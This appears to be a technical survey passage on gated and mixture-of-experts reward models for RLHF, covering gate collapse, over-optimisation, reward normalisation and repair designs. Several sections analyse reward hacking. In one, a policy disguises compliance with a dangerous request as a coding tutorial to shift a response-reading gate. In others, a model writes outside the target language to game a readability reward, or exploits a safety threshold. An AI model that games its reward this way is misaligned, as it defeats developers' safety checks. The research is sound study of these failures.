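The exponential splits into one factor per head, exp(g_k r_k / η). A head with weight g_k therefore affects the policy as it would if it were the only reward and the KL coefficient were η/g_k. If the safety head has a weight of 0.01 and η = 0.5, that coefficient is 50, and a three-point difference in safety reward between two responses changes their relative odds by only 6%.

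An objective with no weight doesn't stay where it was. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy's average score on head j changes, per unit of 1/η, at the rate

g_1 Cov(r_j, r_1) + … + g_K Cov(r_j, r_K),

with the covariances taken over the policy's current responses. If helpfulness has all the weight, the safety score moves according to its covariance with helpfulness alone. In the example this covariance starts at −1.125, and the average safety score falls from −0.5 to −1.86. On most prompts the covariance is probably positive, so single-expert collapse can look harmless on average and do its damage only where the objectives conflict.

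Uniform collapse applies the same trade-off to every prompt. Suppose another user asks how to kill a Python process, and the safety head wrongly penalizes answering because of the wording. Answering scores +1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on safety, while refusing scores −0.5 and +1. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety, the policy answers 92% of the time. With the equal weights of a collapsed gate, it answers 50% of the time.

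No fixed pair of weights handles both requests well. To keep the chance of complying with the dangerous one below 1%, the safety weight must be at least 0.84. At 0.84, the policy answers the harmless question only 11% of the time. Kong and colleagues similarly argue that a policy that mixes adapters in fixed proportions can be best for only some prompts, because safe and risky prompts offer different trade-offs.

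If the heads are redundant, training produces nearly the same policy whatever the weights are. But heads that agree on the training pairs may disagree on the unusual responses that a policy finds later, so redundancy measured on a dataset may not last through policy training.

### Over-optimisation

Even a healthy gate leaves a proxy reward that a policy can push too far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

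R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). By 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak, it has disappeared. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

The same curve fits methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the curve described GPT-4 win rates for policies trained directly on comparisons, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Penalising length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

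More recent work asks how far the preference data can support optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model the gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a divergence of about log(pM), further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Experiments with a 70B gold model and proxies of 0.6B to 4B parameters tested the dependence on M by raising it from 600 to 300,000. The best gold reward closely followed √log M, which grows by only 40% over that range. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled responses, and no policy was trained.

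A collapsed gate adds an error that more comparisons may not remove. Suppose that, across the responses to one prompt, the proxy and reference rewards are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Picking the best of 16 responses by the proxy then raises the reference reward by 1.77ρ standard deviations on average. If ρ is 0.9 on ordinary prompts but −0.8 on the 2% that are dangerous, the reference reward rises by 1.59 standard deviations on the ordinary prompts and falls by 1.41 on the dangerous ones. The average across all prompts still rises by 1.53, so a developer who watches only the average would see almost nothing wrong.

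In this calculation, the reference reward on dangerous prompts falls from the start, whereas the usual over-optimisation curve rises first. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes four possible shapes for the curve, including steady improvement and immediate decline, and argues that the shape depends on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

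Collapse onto one head also loses the benefit of averaging. Suppose five heads estimate the same true reward, which has a variance of 1, and each head's error also has a variance of 1. The table shows the average gains from picking the best of 1,000 responses, again assuming normal distributions.

| Reward | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Average of five, independent errors | 3.5 | 3.0 |
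| Average of five, errors correlated at 0.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 |

When the heads all measure the same thing, uniform weights are the best choice and collapse to a single expert does significant harm. But averaging the heads helps little if their errors are highly correlated. Routing helps only when different prompts need different heads.

Evidence from image generation suggests that keeping several rewards active reduces exploitation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), a model trained only on GenEval, an automatic check of whether images match their descriptions, produced simplified compositions with missing backgrounds. Training on several rewards delayed such shortcuts and made them milder, though they could still become dominant in a long run. A KL penalty mostly slowed the exploitation. Models trained with and without it had similar faults at the same level of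 reward.

A reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons may not predict these effects. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on reward models that reason in text before scoring. These models consistently beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but their advantage shrank and often reversed when policies were trained on them. A collapsed gate that doesn't lower benchmark accuracy could therefore still harm a policy.

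### Normalising the reward changes the weights

The closed-form solution assumes that training uses the unmodified reward. GRPO instead normalises the total reward within each group of responses. Two newer methods normalise each reward separately before summing. MO-GRPO, by Ichihara and colleagues, gives the normalised rewards equal weight. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) allows each normalised reward its own weight, then rescales the sums across the batch.

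The next table applies these methods to the dangerous request when half the group complies. Each entry is the value for complying minus the value for refusing, before any rescaling across the batch.

| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Raw reward | Total normalised (GRPO) | Heads normalised, then weighted (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | −2.55 | −2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.75 | −2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.50 | 2 | 2 |

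Under ordinary GRPO the size of the gap doesn't affect the update, so equal weights push the policy towards refusing as hard as weights of 0.1 and 0.9 do. The 18% figure from the closed-form solution therefore doesn't apply. But a tiny change in the weights can reverse the update. A helpfulness weight of 0.66 pushes the policy towards refusing, and a weight of 0.67 pushes it just as hard towards complying. In a real group, other differences between the responses would make this threshold less sharp.

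The safety head's margin is 3 points, and the helpfulness head's is 1.5 in the opposite direction. Normalising each head discards the difference in size, so under a uniform gate the margins cancel exactly and the reward doesn't favour either response.

Ichihara and colleagues trained models to follow instructions using a quality reward that favours long answers and a second reward for matching a target length. With MO-GRPO, Qwen's quality score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. Ordinary GRPO raised quality to 5.81 but cut the length score to 0.36. They think a model should stay near its starting policy when two equally important rewards conflict, but warn that equal weights can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style.

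With a gated reward, it matters whether the weights are applied before or after normalisation. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its spread. If a developer gives it the weighted scores g_k r_k as separate rewards, this division cancels any g_k that depends only on the prompt, so the gate has the same effect as uniform weights. GDPO preserves the weights by applying them after normalising. For uncorrelated heads, each head's share of the influence is then its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the previous section's example of a dangerous request, safety had 70% of the weight but only 18% of the influence. Normalising the heads first would raise its influence to 88%.

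Normalising within each group enlarges meaningless differences. If all the answers to a coding question are safe, the safety head's scores may differ by only 0.01, but after normalisation they vary as much as any other head's. With three uncorrelated heads and a uniform gate, a third of the influence would come from noise. Dividing by a fixed spread, measured once on a dataset, avoids this. When Ichihara and colleagues tried it on translation, it prevented reward hacking about as well as MO-GRPO did. They caution that the spread differs between types of text, which can make training unstable.

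Rebalancing helps most when one reward is easy to exploit. In the MO-GRPO paper's English-to-Chinese test, the share of a Llama model's outputs that were not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under GRPO, because text in other languages scored well for readability. Under MO-GRPO, the share fell to 5.6%. With GRPO and a penalty for non-Chinese text added to the readability reward, it was 1.2%, so repairing the faulty reward worked at least as well as reweighting it.

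GDPO also preserves information that GRPO loses within the group. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages, ±0.71, whether two responses earn totals of 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, where one response meets both objectives and the other meets neither. On a tool-use task, averaged over five runs of a 1.5B model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation instead reduced correct formatting to zero.

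Even correctly applied weights may not determine the policy's priorities. Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Keeping answers short is much easier than getting them right, so the policy learned to do it fully even at a modest weight. Moderate errors in a gate's weights may therefore matter much less for an easy objective than for a hard one.

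### A gate that reads the response

Conditioning the gate on the response gives the policy another way to raise its reward. For a small change in the response, the change in total reward is

g_1 Δr_1 + … + g_K Δr_K + r_1 Δg_1 + … + r_K Δg_K.

The first K terms reward better scores. The remaining terms reward changes in the gate's weights on those scores, and they are zero when the gate depends only on the prompt. With a softmax gate, these remaining terms equal the sum of g_k (r_k − R) Δz_k, where z_k is the gate's logit for head k. The policy therefore gains by raising the logit of any head that scores the response above the weighted average, R.

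Suppose the policy can also comply with the dangerous request in wording that resembles a coding tutorial. The heads' scores stay at +1 and −2, but the gate weights helpfulness at 0.9 and safety at 0.1. The reward for complying rises from −1.7 to 0.7, close to the 0.85 for refusing. If the plain answer, the disguised answer and the refusal start out equally likely, training with η = 0.5 makes the policy comply 43% of the time, almost always with the disguised answer. With a gate that takes only the prompt as input, the policy would comply 1.2% of the time.

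Arbitrary offsets in the scores also start to matter when the weights depend on the response. Adding 5 to every score from one head has no effect if all responses to a prompt share the same weights. If the weights vary by response, the policy can raise its reward by half a point by shifting a tenth of the weight to that head from the others. Under the pooled-score loss, training can partly correct such offsets, because they affect the total margin whenever two responses have different weights. The mixture loss uses only the difference between two scores from the same head, so it leaves the offsets undetermined.

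Wu and Lu (2025) argue in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* that a reward model's reliability depends on the responses as well as the prompt, which is a reason to let a gate see the response. Their router chooses among separate reward models. It reads both responses, combines them symmetrically, and picks one model to judge the pair. Neither response can therefore get a more favourable judge than the other, though the policy's writing can still affect which model judges both.

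A hand-written gate on the response can prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues changed their length reward so that a short answer earned it only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on the length reward now had a steady effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on reinforcement learning, describes a similar fix. The model had been earning more reward for certain behaviours while its answers got worse, and this stopped once those rewards depended on correctness.

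In both cases, the gate opens only for a correct answer, which the developer can check against a known solution. The extra terms then reward something the developer wants. A learned gate has no such guarantee, because a change of wording might move it. Conditioning on correctness also fails if the model almost never answers correctly. *What Broke & Why* warns that the gate then stays shut, so the policy gets no signal about the other behaviours.

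### PrefMoE's simulated robots

*PrefMoE* provides the most direct published comparison of policies trained on mixture and single-expert rewards, but the policies control simulated robots. Annotators compared pairs of recorded movement segments, 100 of them for walking and maze tasks and 10 for tasks such as closing a drawer. The reward model encodes the robot's states and actions separately. Each of four experts combines the two encodings differently and scores every step, and a gate that takes the whole segment as input sets one weight per expert.

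The experts and gate trained together for up to 10,000 epochs on the pooled-score loss and a small balancing loss. The reward model then scored a fixed set of recordings, and a policy learned from these scores with Implicit Q-Learning, a method for learning from recorded data. The gate's weights depend on the behaviour being scored, but the policy could not influence them by trying new behaviour during training. It could only learn to favour recorded actions that the reward model had scored highly.

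The single-expert baseline is PrefMMT, which has the same architecture with K = 1. The table gives averages over five runs. The first four rows use a standard scale on which expert performance is about 100, and the last row gives the success rate in percent.

| Tasks | One expert | Four experts |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, recordings of mixed quality (3 tasks) | 65.3 | 73.7 |
| Locomotion, partly expert recordings (3 tasks) | 89.5 | 93.2 |
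| Large maze | 36.8 | 44.8 |
| Medium maze | 60.4 | 65.1 |
| Manipulation (5 tasks) | 73.4 | 74.6 |

*PrefMoE* reports overall locomotion scores of 77.4 for one expert and 84.3 for four. But the six individual results for four experts average 83.5, so the advantage is closer to 6 points than 7. According to the text, the single expert narrowly wins on the medium maze, but in the table the four experts lead by 4.7 points. The reported average for the two mazes matches the table.

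The four-expert version was also more robust to bad labels. When the researchers reversed an extra 30% of the labels, it kept 88% of its locomotion score, while the single expert kept 74%. The gap between the two was almost zero with labels from 10 annotators and widened as the number of annotators grew to 100. *PrefMoE* interprets this as experts learning different annotators' criteria.

These results are only indirect evidence about collapse. Without the balancing loss, the gate collapsed onto one expert within the first 1,000 epochs, but *PrefMoE* reports no policy trained on that collapsed model. A model built with one expert only approximates it, because its expert gets the full training signal from the start, while the expert that remains after a collapse shares that signal with three others early in training. The four-expert model also has more parameters and can average out errors.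 Using four experts with fixed equal weights would separate the effect of routing from the effect of averaging, but *PrefMoE* doesn't test this.

*PrefMoE* suggests that its gate drifts towards equal weights on some tasks, but this is equally hard to check because the paper gives no entropies or average weights. Equal weights alone also wouldn't explain why four experts did worse than one at opening a door, since an average of four similar experts should do about as well as one of them.

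### Policies trained on language tasks

No published language-model study seems to have varied only gate collapse and measured the resulting policy. The experiment would keep one set of heads frozen and train a separate policy with each of several gates (working, uniform and stuck on one head). *UMM-RM* measures reward hacking in a policy, but its experts are internal layers, not heads.

Wu and Lu come closest, though their router chooses among four complete reward models rather than heads. For each pair of responses from the policy, the router picks one reward model to label the better response, and the policy trains directly on that label. They compared their router, BayesianRouter, with each reward model alone, a random choice, a majority vote and LASER, an earlier router that picks one reward model for each batch of prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 column shows the percentage of wins against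 the starting policy, and the other two columns show percentage accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge.

| How the reward model is chosen | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest single model | 56.0 | 72.8 | 56.0 |
| Strongest single model on AlpacaEval 2 | 61.9 | 74.2 | 57.0 |
| Random choice | 58.4 | 73.5 | 56.1 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.8 | 74.2 | 56.7 |
| LASER | 60.5 | 74.0 | 56.4 |
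| BayesianRouter | 63.2 | 75.7 | 57.4 |

Using a single fixed model corresponds roughly to single-expert collapse, and a majority vote to uniform weights. On AlpacaEval 2, always using the weakest model scored 7.2 points lower than the best router, while always using the strongest scored only 1.4 points lower. The strongest model alone also beat the majority vote. The loss from collapse thus depended mostly on which model remained in use.

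Wu and Lu also observed routing collapse in LASER, whose selection algorithm often settled on one reward model after a few batches, probably because it had too few results from the others. They give no figures for how often this happened, so LASER's lower scores can't be attributed to collapse alone. BayesianRouter had another advantage, since it first learned each reward model's strengths from about 50,000 labelled comparisons. Wu and Lu don't report the variation between runs, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain.

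Wang, Mu and colleagues ran the only test with a gated reward model, a small one. They refitted the gate of their regularised mixture, which has distinct heads, to favour either creativity or scientific rigour. They then used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on either the refitted or the original reward for 1,000 steps, sampling four responses per prompt. A language model compared the resulting policies on 200 test prompts.

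The policy trained on the refitted reward won 53.0% to 45.5% on creativity and 52.0% to 44.5% on scientific rigour. Each result is a lead of 15 prompts out of 200, which would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time if the policies were equally good. The refitted versions were also slightly ahead on overall quality.

Both gates in this test came from a working mixture, so the test measures the value of adapting the weights, not the harm from collapse. It also suggests that large changes in a reward model may have modest effects on a policy. Refitting the gate raised the reward model's accuracy by at least 31 points on creativity and by 7.5 on scientific rigour, but the two policies' leads were the same size.

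## Designs that avoid or repair a collapsed gate

Temperature, noise and balancing losses adjust a gate that still learns its weights from preference data. Other designs restrict the gate more. Some fix the routing with task labels or a hand-written rule, and one removes the router after training. Some use an algorithm that chooses among complete reward models and keeps trying the ones it has rarely selected. Others freeze the heads and retrain only the gate.

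### Routing by task labels

*DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) trains its router separately from the rest of the reward model. The router, which is the model's outer layer, is a small classifier that assigns each input to one of five tasks: text creation, roleplay, chitchat, objective knowledge questions, and subjective knowledge questions. Quan trained it on task labels and then froze it. Because the preference loss doesn't update the router, an expert that starts slightly ahead doesn't receive more inputs as a result, which prevents the feedback loop behind single-expert collapse.

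Each task has its own reward model because data from one task can interfere with another. Quan trained small reward models on three tasks, separately and together, and measured the percentage of test pairs they ranked correctly.

| Test task | Trained on that task only | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 52.0 |
| Chitchat | 54.3 | 51.5 |
| Text creation | 58.1 | 54.8 |

Within each task, an inner layer splits quality into five or six capabilities, such as empathy and conversational sense for roleplay. Quan first trained a model on 60% of the task's preference data, then made an expert for each capability by adding small trainable matrices (LoRA) to that model. The labels for these experts came from Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, which compared each pair of responses twice with the order swapped. Quan kept only the pairs on which both answers agreed, then trained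 a small network on the remaining 40% of the task's data to combine the experts' internal outputs into one score.

Accuracy on roleplay rose from 56% after the first stage to 68% after the last. Across the tasks, DMoERM agreed with human preferences 6 to 8 percentage points more often than the alternatives, which included a single reward model, three kinds of ensemble and GPT-4. The comparison favours DMoERM somewhat, because Ernie Bot's labels gave it information that the other trained models lacked. A version without the outer layer came second, so task routing accounts for only part of the gain.

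Quan also optimised policies against the reward, but only on roleplay, so this tests how capabilities are combined, not the router. When the reward models were used to pick the best of up to 60,000 responses, the ensembles over-optimised to varying degrees, while DMoERM's reference reward stayed stable beyond 8,000 responses.

The fixed task list is the main weakness. Of Quan's 21,680 examples, 709 concern mathematics, code, translation and other subjects outside the five tasks, and the router has to send any such input to one of the five. None of the tasks is about safety, so a dangerous request phrased as roleplay goes to the roleplay model. The network that combines the capabilities can also learn to ignore some of them, and Quan doesn't measure how much each one influences the score. The design is also expensive. The capability labels cost about $3,000, and each task took about 80 GPU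 hours, eight times as long as an ordinary reward model of the same size.

### A hand-written switch

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) uses a fixed rule to combine two reward models, one trained for helpfulness and one for safety. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Meta tagged the prompts likely to elicit unsafe responses. The reward is the safety score if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, Meta converted the selected score back to a logit and standardised it.

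Each model was more accurate than the other on its own kind of comparison, but the helpfulness model had the larger lead. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety comparisons, the safety model led by only 64.5% to 62.8%, though its lead grew to 4.4 points when annotators saw a large difference between the responses.

This switch can't collapse, because only the two scores are learned, but it can still make mistakes. At a threshold of 0.15, the safety model caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's test set, and 11% of the responses it flagged were safe. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that isn't flagged gets its full helpfulness score. Helpfulness has no weight on tagged prompts, so a curt refusal can score as high as a useful and safe answer.

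The threshold also makes the weighting depend on the response, which gives the policy some control over it. Suppose a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. Raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 increases its reward before standardisation from −1.8 to 2.2, but further improvements in safety add nothing. If the helpfulness score is instead 0.05, the same change in safety score lowers the reward from −1.8 to −2.9, which penalises the policy for crossing the threshold.

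### Merging the experts after training

*UMM-RM* removes the router from its expert layers before the reward model scores a policy. Training starts from an ordinary, or dense, reward model and turns each feed-forward layer into eight experts. These are the shared expert, with its fixed weight α, and seven others, of which the router uses two, four or six on each token. After training, a weighted average of the experts' parameters replaces them:

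merged layer = α · (shared expert) + ḡ_1 · (expert 1) + … + ḡ_7 · (expert 7).

The weights ḡ_1 to ḡ_7 sum to 1 − α. They are meant to match each expert's average routing weight and are learned in up to 200 training steps on a small set of examples. The resulting reward model is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

Averaging the experts' parameters differs from averaging their outputs, because feed-forward layers are nonlinear. If one expert computes max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), the average of their outputs is |x|/2, but averaging their parameters gives a unit that outputs zero for every x. Parameter averaging approximates output averaging best when the experts stay similar, which is plausible here because they start as copies. With linear reward heads the merge would be exact, but the merged model would have the same weights on every prompt, like a collapsed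 gate.

The main experiment trained policies with PPO for 3,000 steps and no KL penalty. A larger reward model based on Llama-3 8B gave the reference reward. With a dense TinyLlama reward model, the proxy reward kept rising while the reference reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, both rewards rose, and the reference reward fell only slightly near the end. Versions with four or six routed experts worked better than the version with two. All three had higher reference rewards than ensembles of four reward models, and the four- and six-expert versions also beat WARM, which averages the parameters of separately trained reward models.

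The difference was smaller when GPT-4.1 nano compared the policies' answers. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for policies trained on the merged reward.

| Routed experts per token | Against a policy trained on the dense reward | Against the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.9, 43.0, 28.1 | 36.4, 27.3, 36.3 |
| 4 | 30.6, 45.5, 23.9 | 32.2, 37.5, 30.3 |
| 6 | 36.4, 40.3, 23.3 | 32.3, 39.9, 27.8 |

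With two routed experts, the policy was no better after 3,000 training steps than at the start, according to this judge. With six, it had a lead of only 4.5 points. The dense TinyLlama model is also a weak baseline. In separate accuracy tests, it ranked 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the merged model with six routed experts ranked 57.6% correctly.

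Merging itself seems to help the policy in some settings. With four or six routed experts, policies trained with the merged model got higher reference rewards than those trained with the same mixture before merging. The merged model was about as accurate on preference data as the unmerged mixture. With six routed experts, it scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher on three tests. With two, it scored 3.4 points lower on one test and slightly higher on the others. Two of these tests had only 500 comparisons, so most of the differences could be due to chance.

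*UMM-RM* reports no measure of expert use, such as routing entropy or the share of tokens each expert received, and no measure of how similar the experts became, so the router may have collapsed undetected before the merge. Six of the seven routed experts were also active on every token, so the router could leave out only one. The benefit could come from diverse experts, as *UMM-RM* proposes, or simply from averaging.

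Because its weight is fixed, the shared expert always trains, but one routed expert can still dominate the others. Of the four values tested for α, 0.5 gave the highest reference reward and 0.9 the lowest. At 0.9 the routed experts contribute very little, so the reward model is close to a dense one.

### Choosing among whole reward models

After merging, the mix of experts no longer changes with the prompt. Wu and Lu's router still adapts to the prompt, but it chooses among four complete reward models that other groups had already trained. A reward model that the router rarely or never picks therefore doesn't get worse, which removes half of the feedback loop. The remaining risk is that the router settles on one model before it has learned enough about the others.

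Wu and Lu observed this in LASeR, the earlier router. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward model as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm learns the value of each option only by trying it. For each batch of prompts, the LinUCB algorithm estimates the value of every reward model, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the model with the highest total.

LinUCB can lock in to one reward model, as a simplified example shows. Suppose reward model A has an estimated value of 0.6 after 2,500 trials, and B has 0.5 after 25. Under standard assumptions, the uncertainties are 0.02 and 0.20. If the bonus is 0.4 times the uncertainty, the totals are 0.61 for A and 0.58 for B, so LinUCB picks A. B's total stays at 0.58 until B is used again. If A's estimate also holds steady, LinUCB never tries B again, even if the 25 trials underestimated B's value.

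Wu and Lu's BayesianRouter uses Thompson sampling instead. It keeps a probability distribution for each reward model's value, draws a random value from each distribution, and picks the model with the highest draw. In the example, it would choose B about 31% of the time. With more trials, B's distribution narrows, and B is chosen less often if it really is worse. A rarely chosen model therefore gets extra chances because its value is uncertain, whereas under a softmax gate a model with a low weight also gets a weak learning signal. BayesianRouter also chooses separately for each pair of responses, making 64 choices per batch where LASER makes one.

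Before policy training, a small network learns from labelled comparisons to predict which reward model will be right when two disagree. Its estimates become the starting averages of the online router's distributions. The starting variance is 0.02, which gives each estimate as much weight as 50 trials in the simplified example.

Exploration contributed less than this starting knowledge. On AlpacaEval 2, policies trained with the full method beat the starting policy 63.2% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the offline estimates alone and 61.0% for exploration alone. LASER did worse than the best single reward model in these experiments, but Nguyen and colleagues had found that it beat the best single model by an average of 1.45 points on three reasoning datasets. Early lock-in may therefore depend on the task and the available reward models.

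In a separate simulation, Wu and Lu measured how often each method picked a reward model that gave the right label. They used 2,939 comparisons from RewardBench 2, keeping only those that at least one of the four reward models ranked correctly.

| How the label was chosen | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Random reward model | 84.5 |
| LASER | 85.5 |
| Exploration without offline estimates | 85.7 |
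| Strongest single reward model | 87.7 |
| Offline estimates only | 87.9 |
| BayesianRouter | 88.2 |

The strongest reward model got 12.3% of the comparisons wrong, but at least one other model was right on each of these, so a perfect router would score 100%. BayesianRouter gained only 0.6 points over the strongest model, or 17 comparisons. Knowing which reward model to trust didn't transfer well to new kinds of comparison, as the offline router did much better on test data from one of the datasets that supplied its training comparisons. There it scored 90.3%, and the strongest single model scored 81.4%.

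The online router may learn so little because its reward does not depend on whether a label is right. The reward is the negative of the policy's own loss under direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on labelled pairs. This loss is low when the policy already favours the labelled winner. For example, if the policy's scaled preference for response A over B, measured relative to its starting point, is 1, labelling A as the winner gives a loss of 0.31 and labelling B gives 1.31, whichever response is better.

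The router is rewarded for picking reward models that agree with what the policy has learned, and the policy learned it from the router's earlier picks. A reward model favoured early could therefore keep being picked even when the algorithm explores. Nguyen and colleagues defend a similar signal by pointing out that a policy usually starts with some ability to tell good responses from bad ones, so a low loss suggests an informative label. Wu and Lu also compared the chosen model's loss with the average loss across all four. Without the offline estimates, this raised labelling accuracy from 85.7% to 87.7%, but it requires running every reward model on every pair.

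Choosing whole reward models solves the problem of unequal scales. Each model supplies only a label, so one with widely spread scores has no more influence than one with a narrow range. This advantage would disappear if the policy trained on the scores themselves, a setup Wu and Lu didn't test.

Routing can also depend on how confident a reward model is. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (Xu et al., 2025) uses a fast reward model for clear comparisons and sends uncertain ones to a stronger but more expensive language model. This worked better than sending random comparisons to the stronger model at the same cost. The design has no gate that could collapse, but when the reward model is confidently wrong, the comparison is never sent to the stronger model.

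### Refitting the gate on frozen heads

A model that already has good heads may need only a new gate. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, using the Hedge method to refit gates to seven RPR attributes with 50 examples per attribute. The table gives average accuracy after refitting, with the gain in brackets, for two backbones and two training datasets. HyRe is the ensemble that uses one set of weights for all prompts.

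| Model | Llama 3B, preference-700K | Qwen 8B, preference-700K | Llama 3B, LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised mixture | 72.10 (+25.81) | 80.21 (+36.09) | 79.18 (+21.78) |
| Plain mixture | 53.47 (+9.57) | 65.92 (+21.49) | 78.71 (+16.38) |
| MiCRo | 53.25 (+9.35) | 46.66 (+2.94) | 76.37 (+15.18) |
| HyRe | 49.50 (+5.98) | 47.87 (+3.70) | 79.97 (+16.96) |
| ArmoRM | 42.87 (+0.63) | – | – |

In the first column's setting, even five examples raised the regularised mixture's accuracy by about 14 points, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 examples. The regularised mixture's largest lead over the plain one was on humour, where both started at 29.8% but the regularised mixture reached 80.6% and the plain one 36.5%. The plain mixture finished ahead on factual accuracy, with 89.2% compared with 83.6%.

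The other two columns weaken the case for regularisation. With the Qwen backbone, the plain mixture gained 21.49 points, more than twice as much as with Llama, so a gate can sometimes be useful even after ordinary training. After training on LMArena, the regularised mixture again gained the most, but partly because it started about five points below the plain one, and HyRe finished slightly ahead of both.

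Each of HyRe's refits concerns one attribute, so the same weights might suit every prompt. A high score on the test therefore shows that the heads can be recombined, but not that the new gate varies its weights with the prompt.

ArmoRM's accuracy didn't change on five of the seven attributes. Its heads are named after qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and none is about humour or storytelling, which may explain why reweighting had so little effect. The refit may also have been too short for the gate to adapt, since fifty examples in batches of 32 give only about 20 updates over ten epochs. If the researchers kept ArmoRM's gate temperature of 10, each update would have changed the weights much less than at a temperature of 1.

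A second test, on PersonalLLM, gave much smaller gains. Each of five simulated users weighted ten reward models differently, and the researchers refitted the gate with 50 of that user's choices. The regularised mixture rose by 2.47 points to 94.10%, while the plain mixture fell by 0.74 to 92.73% and MiCRo fell by 0.90. But the plain mixture had scored 93.47% before refitting, only 0.63 points below the regularised mixture after it was refitted for every user.

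### Why refitting needs heads that disagree

Refitting the gate changes only the weights used to average the head margins, and a weighted average always lies between the smallest and largest margins. If every head scores the wrong response higher, so does the weighted average, whatever the weights. Accuracy after refitting therefore can't exceed the share of comparisons on which at least one head scores the correct response higher.

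The more correlated the heads are, the less the gate can change the rankings. If two heads have normally distributed margins centred on zero, with correlation ρ, they disagree about the winner in a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of comparisons. That fraction is half at a correlation of 0, 30% at 0.6 and 10% at 0.95. Identical heads never disagree, so training the gate on new data would not change any rankings.

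The weights also can't be negative, so the gate can't represent a preference opposed to all the heads. On humour, ArmoRM was right 14.3% of the time both before and after refitting. Reversing all its rankings would have scored 85.7%, more than the regularised mixture's 80.6%. ArmoRM's scores evidently distinguished the two kinds of response, but its gate couldn't reverse the ranking.

Refitting can make results worse when heads differ only slightly. The Hedge targets are very sharp at the temperature used here, so with only 50 examples the gate may move weight towards heads that did best by chance and lose the benefit of averaging in the others. This could explain why the plain mixture got worse on PersonalLLM.

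When heads train alongside a gate that collapses early, those given little weight receive little training signal, and raising their weight later won't replace the training they missed. ArmoRM avoids this problem by training its heads before its gate.

### Which failures remain

None of these designs makes existing heads more distinct. DMoERM gets different experts by training them on different labels, and a router over whole reward models depends on how different those models already are. Two of the four reward models in Wu and Lu's experiments came from the same GRM family.

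| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Task labels (DMoERM) | Collapse of the router during preference training | Inputs outside the listed tasks, and capabilities that the combining network ignores |
| Hand-written switch (Llama 2) | Both kinds of gate collapse | Missed unsafe responses, and a threshold that the policy can exploit |
| Merged experts (UMM-RM) | Dependence on a router when scoring the policy | Undetected collapse during training, and no routing by prompt afterwards |
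| Bandit over reward models (BayesianRouter) | Permanent neglect caused by a few unlucky trials | Errors that all the reward models share, and feedback that favours agreement with the policy |
| Refitted gate | Uniform or misplaced weights, given labelled examples of the new preference | Redundant or undertrained heads, and preferences opposed to every head |
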